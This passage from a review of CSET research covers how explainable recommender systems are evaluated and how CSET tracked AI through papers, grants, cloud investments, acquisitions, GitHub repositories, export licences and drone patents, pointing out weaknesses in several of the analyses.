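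This suggests that the problem goes well beyond recommendation systems, but the 0.7% is not directly comparable to the 19% for surveys in the CSET review. Siu and his co-authors asked how many papers that claim human explainability back up the claim, yet they give the 0.7% as a share of explainable-AI papers in general. Some of those papers may never have claimed that their explanations would help anyone, so the share with human tests should be higher among those that did.

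For recommendation systems, even tests that involve people may not show that any working system helps them. In *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, a position paper from September 2025, Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein split the making of an explanation into four steps: generating the reasons, producing an abstract version of them, putting that into a format such as text or a chart, and communicating it to the user. Researchers who develop new methods mostly evaluate the first two steps. Those who study users evaluate the last two, often with simulated recommendations and explanations rather than output from a working system.

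The position paper also shows how researchers can mistake one kind of evidence for another. Some score written explanations by how closely they match users' reviews of the same products. This is easy to do, but people tend to leave reviews when they feel strongly, and some types of people leave more reviews than others. Surveys have a similar weakness, because asking users whether an explanation improved their understanding may give a different result from testing their understanding before and after they see it.

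The choice of participants also matters. Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 124 papers with user studies of such explanations, because research in other areas had suggested that people's characteristics affect how they see an explanation. According to the position paper, most of the studies recruited participants from rich Western countries, even when the system was meant for a much more diverse public. More surveys of the same kind would fill only part of the gap the CSET authors found.

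Researchers have started work on the standards that Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner asked for. Stumpf, Teso and Daly reported on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where participants worked on reusable experiment designs for evaluating explanations. The participants wanted both standardised metrics and criteria that suit the context. These aims conflict because a measure that works for film recommendations may be of little use to a doctor.

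Cost is another obstacle, and some researchers hope that language models can replace human judges, much as CSET's own team had tried them as annotators. *XAI-Arena* (Feuerriegel, 2026) had language models rate explanations on qualities such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness, from the point of view of different kinds of user. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the explanations in the same order. That is close enough to be useful for screening out poor explanations before a user study. But predicted ratings can at best replace a survey at lower cost, and researchers still have to observe people making decisions to learn whether an explanation improves those decisions.

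## Tracking technology through research, money, code and patents

Most of Schoeberl's other work at CSET measured how technologies develop and who pays for them. He and his colleagues counted records such as papers, grants, company deals, software projects and export licences.

His name is on the title pages of two more CSET briefs, one on federal grants and one on company acquisitions, and of a comment that CSET sent to the Commerce Department. At least eight of the 21 items on his staff page therefore carry his name. The findings of the 13 data snapshots are best credited to CSET.

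### Finding promising research

Experts can judge which new research might lead to applications, but they mostly know their own specialities. So in a trial with papers linked to the US Department of Defense, Probasco and Schoeberl used citation data to choose which research areas the experts would discuss.

Instead of searching by keyword, they took papers by authors at the department's institutions and looked up which research clusters contained them. This alone ruled out little, because 34,387 of the 85,643 clusters, or 40%, had at least one such paper. They then applied four filters:

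- One of the department's papers had to be central to the cluster or among its most cited.
- A paper in another cluster had to cite one of the department's papers.
- The cluster had to be at or above the 80th percentile for citations from other clusters.
- CSET's classifier had to label at least half of the cluster's papers as AI.

The second and third filters are based on the assumption that research is moving towards applications when people in other areas cite it. Each cluster's percentiles rank it only against clusters of similar age and size, since older clusters have had longer to collect papers. Probasco and Schoeberl measured growth in the same way, using papers from 2019 to 2023.

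This left 17 clusters, all at or above the 90th percentile for both growth and outside citations. The two authors kept the number small partly because they thought experts could review no more than about 20.

They decided against taking the clusters with the highest share of Defense Department papers because those covered subjects the department already knew well, such as infrared target recognition and searching with drones.

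Six people with experience of the department's AI work received the list a week before meeting for a guided discussion. The table shows four of the clusters and what the experts thought of them.

| Subject of cluster | Papers labelled AI | Growth percentile | Outside citation percentile | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural radiance fields (3D scenes built by neural networks) | 90% | 100 | 100 | Relevant to robots and navigation |
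| Training deep neural networks | 93% | 99 | 99 | Too general to be informative |
| Soft robotics | 81% | 100 | 99 | Useful, with clearer applications |
| Detecting forged images | 71% | 98 | 90 | Surprising and largely unfamiliar |

Eight of the 17 clusters concerned robots or navigation, and the experts thought that together these could matter for military drones on land, at sea and underwater. The individual cluster that interested the experts most was on forged images, where they saw possible links to disinformation and clandestine operations. That cluster tied for the lowest outside citation score on the list, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have removed it.

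Large language models were an obvious omission from the 2024 list, in which no cluster had more than 2% of its papers labelled as language processing. One reason is that papers appear some time after the discoveries they describe. CSET also redraws the clusters only every two years, so very new research may be in an older cluster. The experts noticed the omission, which is a good argument for including them in the process.

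The filters also favoured basic research, because the Defense Department publishes little applied work and clusters made up mostly of AI papers tend to be about general methods. Probasco and Schoeberl suggested that later users might try clusters in which 25 to 75% of the papers are about AI. They also found that the experts with the largest personal networks had less use for the data than the others.

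The trial showed that the data can start a useful discussion, but it did not test whether the method finds research that later matters, and it had no comparison group of experts working without the list. Someone could test the method by running the same filters on data from ten years ago and checking what became of the selected clusters. That would be hard for outsiders, because the public Map of Science does not offer this selection method and some of the underlying data are proprietary. Probasco and Schoeberl said that the approach cannot reliably predict applications.

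### Federal grants and contracts

Grant records are a better source on government funding than research papers, which often don't name their funders. *Spurring Science* (2023) was Schoeberl's second work as first author, written with Hanna Dohmen, then a research analyst at CSET. It analysed 235,692 grants that US federal agencies awarded between January 2017 and May 2023. Only 19,459 of the grants, about 8%, were for AI, although CSET's staff page describes all of them as AI grants.

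The records came from Dimensions, a commercial research database whose software assigns grants to fields of research. Schoeberl and Dohmen counted a grant as AI if it was in the field "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". They read a random sample of 200 grants and judged the labels good enough for their purposes, but did not publish an error rate. The field's name suggests the count includes some image processing with little connection to AI.

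Companies received 23% of the AI grants, compared with 6% of grants in all other fields. Universities received about 76% of all grants, with roughly the same share in AI as elsewhere. Other recipients, such as hospitals, non-profits and government bodies, must therefore have had a smaller share in AI, which mainly offset the larger share for companies.

AI also made up 23% of the grants that companies received, more than any other field. The two percentages match because there happened to be about as many AI grants as grants to companies. Companies' share of AI grants was about four times their share of grants in other fields. The brief's conclusion misstates this as industry receiving four times as many grants for AI as for other fields, when 77% of companies' grants were for other subjects.

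Defence agencies provide much of the funding that goes to industry. The National Science Foundation awarded the most AI grants, about 8,800, but these were 13% of all its grants. The Navy awarded about 2,300, or 28% of its grants. Of the ten agencies that gave the largest share of their AI grants to companies, seven belonged to the Defense Department. Several of these gave companies a smaller share of the money than of the grants, so counting their grants overstates industry's role.

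Most of the companies were small. Schoeberl and Dohmen found 61% of them in Crunchbase, a database of businesses, and 78% of those had 100 or fewer employees. Crunchbase covers large companies better than small ones, so the true share of small companies is probably higher.

The number of AI grants stayed at about 3,200 a year, and their share of all grants barely changed. Overall government support for AI may not have been flat, because the brief covers only grants for specific projects, not block grants or contracts, and its data end about six months after the release of ChatGPT.

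Two CSET snapshots from 2023 used government contract data from a company called Govini. *Examining Key Tech Areas in Government Contracts Data* searched for tools that generate software automatically or let people build it with little or no code, which could help agencies that are short of programmers. The search required exact wording, so it would miss a contract that described the same tool differently. *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* used the data to examine the industry side of procurement.

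### Cloud companies' investments

Many AI developers rent computing power from cloud providers, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft controlled two-thirds of that market in 2024. CSET's *Funding the AI Cloud* examined three ways these companies could use their position to gain influence over AI: building data centres, giving away software and investing in startups.

For the first part, CSET collected announcements from company websites and news reports. Between January and July 2024, the three companies announced 21 investments in 15 countries, worth $130 billion. Amazon accounted for more than half the money. The largest single commitment CSET describes was Amazon's $35 billion for data centres in Virginia. Japan was to receive nearly $18 billion from the three companies combined.

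The $130 billion is what the companies promised, not what they spent in those seven months. Amazon's Virginia project, for example, is due to take decades. Sixteen of the 21 deals also included training, for at least 8.25 million workers in total. CSET warned that people who learn one company's tools may be reluctant to switch to another's, and that the first provider to build both data centres and a trained workforce in a country could dominate its market.

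Spending has since grown greatly. ORF America's *Behind the Billions* lists planned capital spending for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet and $175 billion at Microsoft, though these figures cover more than cloud computing.

In the second part, CSET counted the free software packages that the three companies had published on their official cloud profiles on GitHub. They had released more than 4,000 since 2010, 2,279 of them from Microsoft. Amazon had the fewest packages but the most "stars", which users give to projects they like. CSET compared the free packages to products a shop sells at a loss to attract customers. The comparison is plausible because many of the tools only work on one company's cloud. However, neither stars nor downloads show whether a developer later became a paying customer.

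The third part used PitchBook, a database of company finance. CSET found that Alphabet had made 4,281 investment deals since 2011, including nearly 1,100 in AI companies. Microsoft had made 511 AI investments and Amazon 220. AI's share of deals had risen at all three companies, reaching half at Microsoft and Amazon from 2023. About 42% of the three companies' deals were through programmes that help young startups, often with free cloud computing.

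Counting deals gives a small startup the same weight as a major AI developer. Microsoft's January 2023 agreement to provide OpenAI with $10 billion in cash and cloud credits counts as one deal, though it probably matters more to the AI market than hundreds of the others.

### Acquisitions of AI companies

In *Acquiring AI Companies* (2024), Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl also mention the OpenAI agreement. They used PitchBook to count full takeovers from 2014 to 2023 in which the buyer or the target was an AI company and at least one of the two was American. The annual count rose from 247 in 2014 to a peak of 871 in 2021, then fell to 523 in 2023. Non-AI companies buying AI companies accounted for about 10% of these deals in 2014 and nearly 45% in 2023.

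That second trend depends on which companies count as AI companies. PitchBook's labels rely partly on how companies describe themselves, and the brief's example of a "non-AI" buyer is Apple, which it also calls a leader in the AI industry. Apple bought only about 30 AI companies, far too few to explain the trend, but other buyers may be mislabelled too. More than half of the "non-AI" buyers were in information technology.

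The brief's figures are also inconsistent. The summary gives a total of 4,354 deals, while the main text gives 4,586. Alphabet has 23 acquisitions of AI companies in one and 18 in the other.

Whichever figures are right, takeovers were spread across many buyers. The main text lists 1,446 buyers of AI companies, 82% of which bought only one. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were among the most frequent buyers. They bought companies an average of 4.8 years after founding, compared with 7.4 years for other buyers. This could mean that big companies remove rivals early or that they are better at spotting promising technology, but the data don't show which.

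The three authors recommended that competition authorities keep watching the large technology companies and update their procedures to cover partnerships like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. That deal gave Microsoft many of the benefits of a takeover without triggering a merger review. The brief leaves it out of its count, which includes only complete takeovers. The authors also wanted the US committee that reviews foreign investment to have more capacity, so that it could examine deals with less obvious links to countries such as China.

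### Popular code and code that people use

CSET's GitHub snapshots from 2022 dealt with the problem, shared by the cloud study, that a popular project may not be widely used. They drew on a dataset of 291,264 public repositories (folders of code and related files). CSET's *GitHub Data* explains that a repository qualified if a paper in the merged corpus mentioned it or it had an AI-related tag.

In *Popularity != Public Implementation*, CSET ranked organisations on three measures of their AI repositories. Microsoft had the most stars and the most "commits", or accepted changes to the code. But Explosion, a German company that makes the language-processing package spaCy, had the most other public projects relying on its code, ten times as many as Microsoft.

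Starring a repository takes one click and works much like a bookmark, so a developer may star a Microsoft project out of interest and never install it. Developers can also build spaCy into thousands of programs without ever starring it. Counting the programs that rely on a tool is therefore a better measure of use, but CSET could not see private code inside companies, where Microsoft's tools may be more common.

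The other snapshots used the same data. CSET reported that the number of AI repositories was growing while the average number of commits and copies per repository was falling, and interpreted this as developers spreading out over more projects. Newer repositories have also had less time to attract contributors, which may explain some of the fall. *Tech Proliferation* followed repositories before and after the publication of papers that cited them, and *Global GitHub* reported growing numbers of organisations joining from countries such as Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and India.

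### Export licences and open data

Two snapshots on export controls showed how much a percentage can depend on what analysts count. Critics of the Biden administration had pointed out that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security approved nearly all applications to export controlled technology to China. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* found that the average approval rate for 2018 to 2022 was about 93% if analysts counted only approvals and refusals, but 73% if they also counted applications the bureau had returned without a decision.

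Neither figure measures how strict the controls were. Applying is slow and expensive, so companies rarely ask for a licence they expect the bureau to refuse. The bureau also does not publish separate results for more and less sensitive goods, so a high approval rate could mostly reflect harmless items.

In the second part, CSET recommended looking at the value of licences as well as their number. It reported that the value of refused applications rose from $0.69 million in the 2020 financial year to $291.6 million in 2021. Both amounts should probably be in billions, which would leave the rise just as steep. The first part quotes the bureau as reviewing $204.8 billion of applications for China in 2022, which is inconsistent with the second part's averages of under $200 million a year for both approvals and refusals.

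Schoeberl and six colleagues addressed some of these problems when the Commerce Department asked how to make its data more useful for AI. In *Commerce RFI Response AI and Open Government Data Assets* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024), they recommended that the department publish data as downloadable tables instead of PDFs, use standard codes for organisations and occupations, and explain what each figure does and does not count. They asked for downloadable licensing data, and for complete dates and countries on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. They also advised the department to check that nobody could identify individuals from the data it released.

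### Patents and drones

CSET's patent series grouped inventions much as the Map of Science groups papers. According to CSET, its patent clusters join related patents through both citations and similar text. Comparing text can connect inventors who work on the same problem without citing each other. The clusters cannot show inventions that companies keep secret, and a patent does not prove that anyone has made or sold the product.

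In *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, Schoeberl and his three co-authors found that most of the companies they studied develop small drones. They counted companies rather than sales, and a single large manufacturer could outsell dozens of the others.
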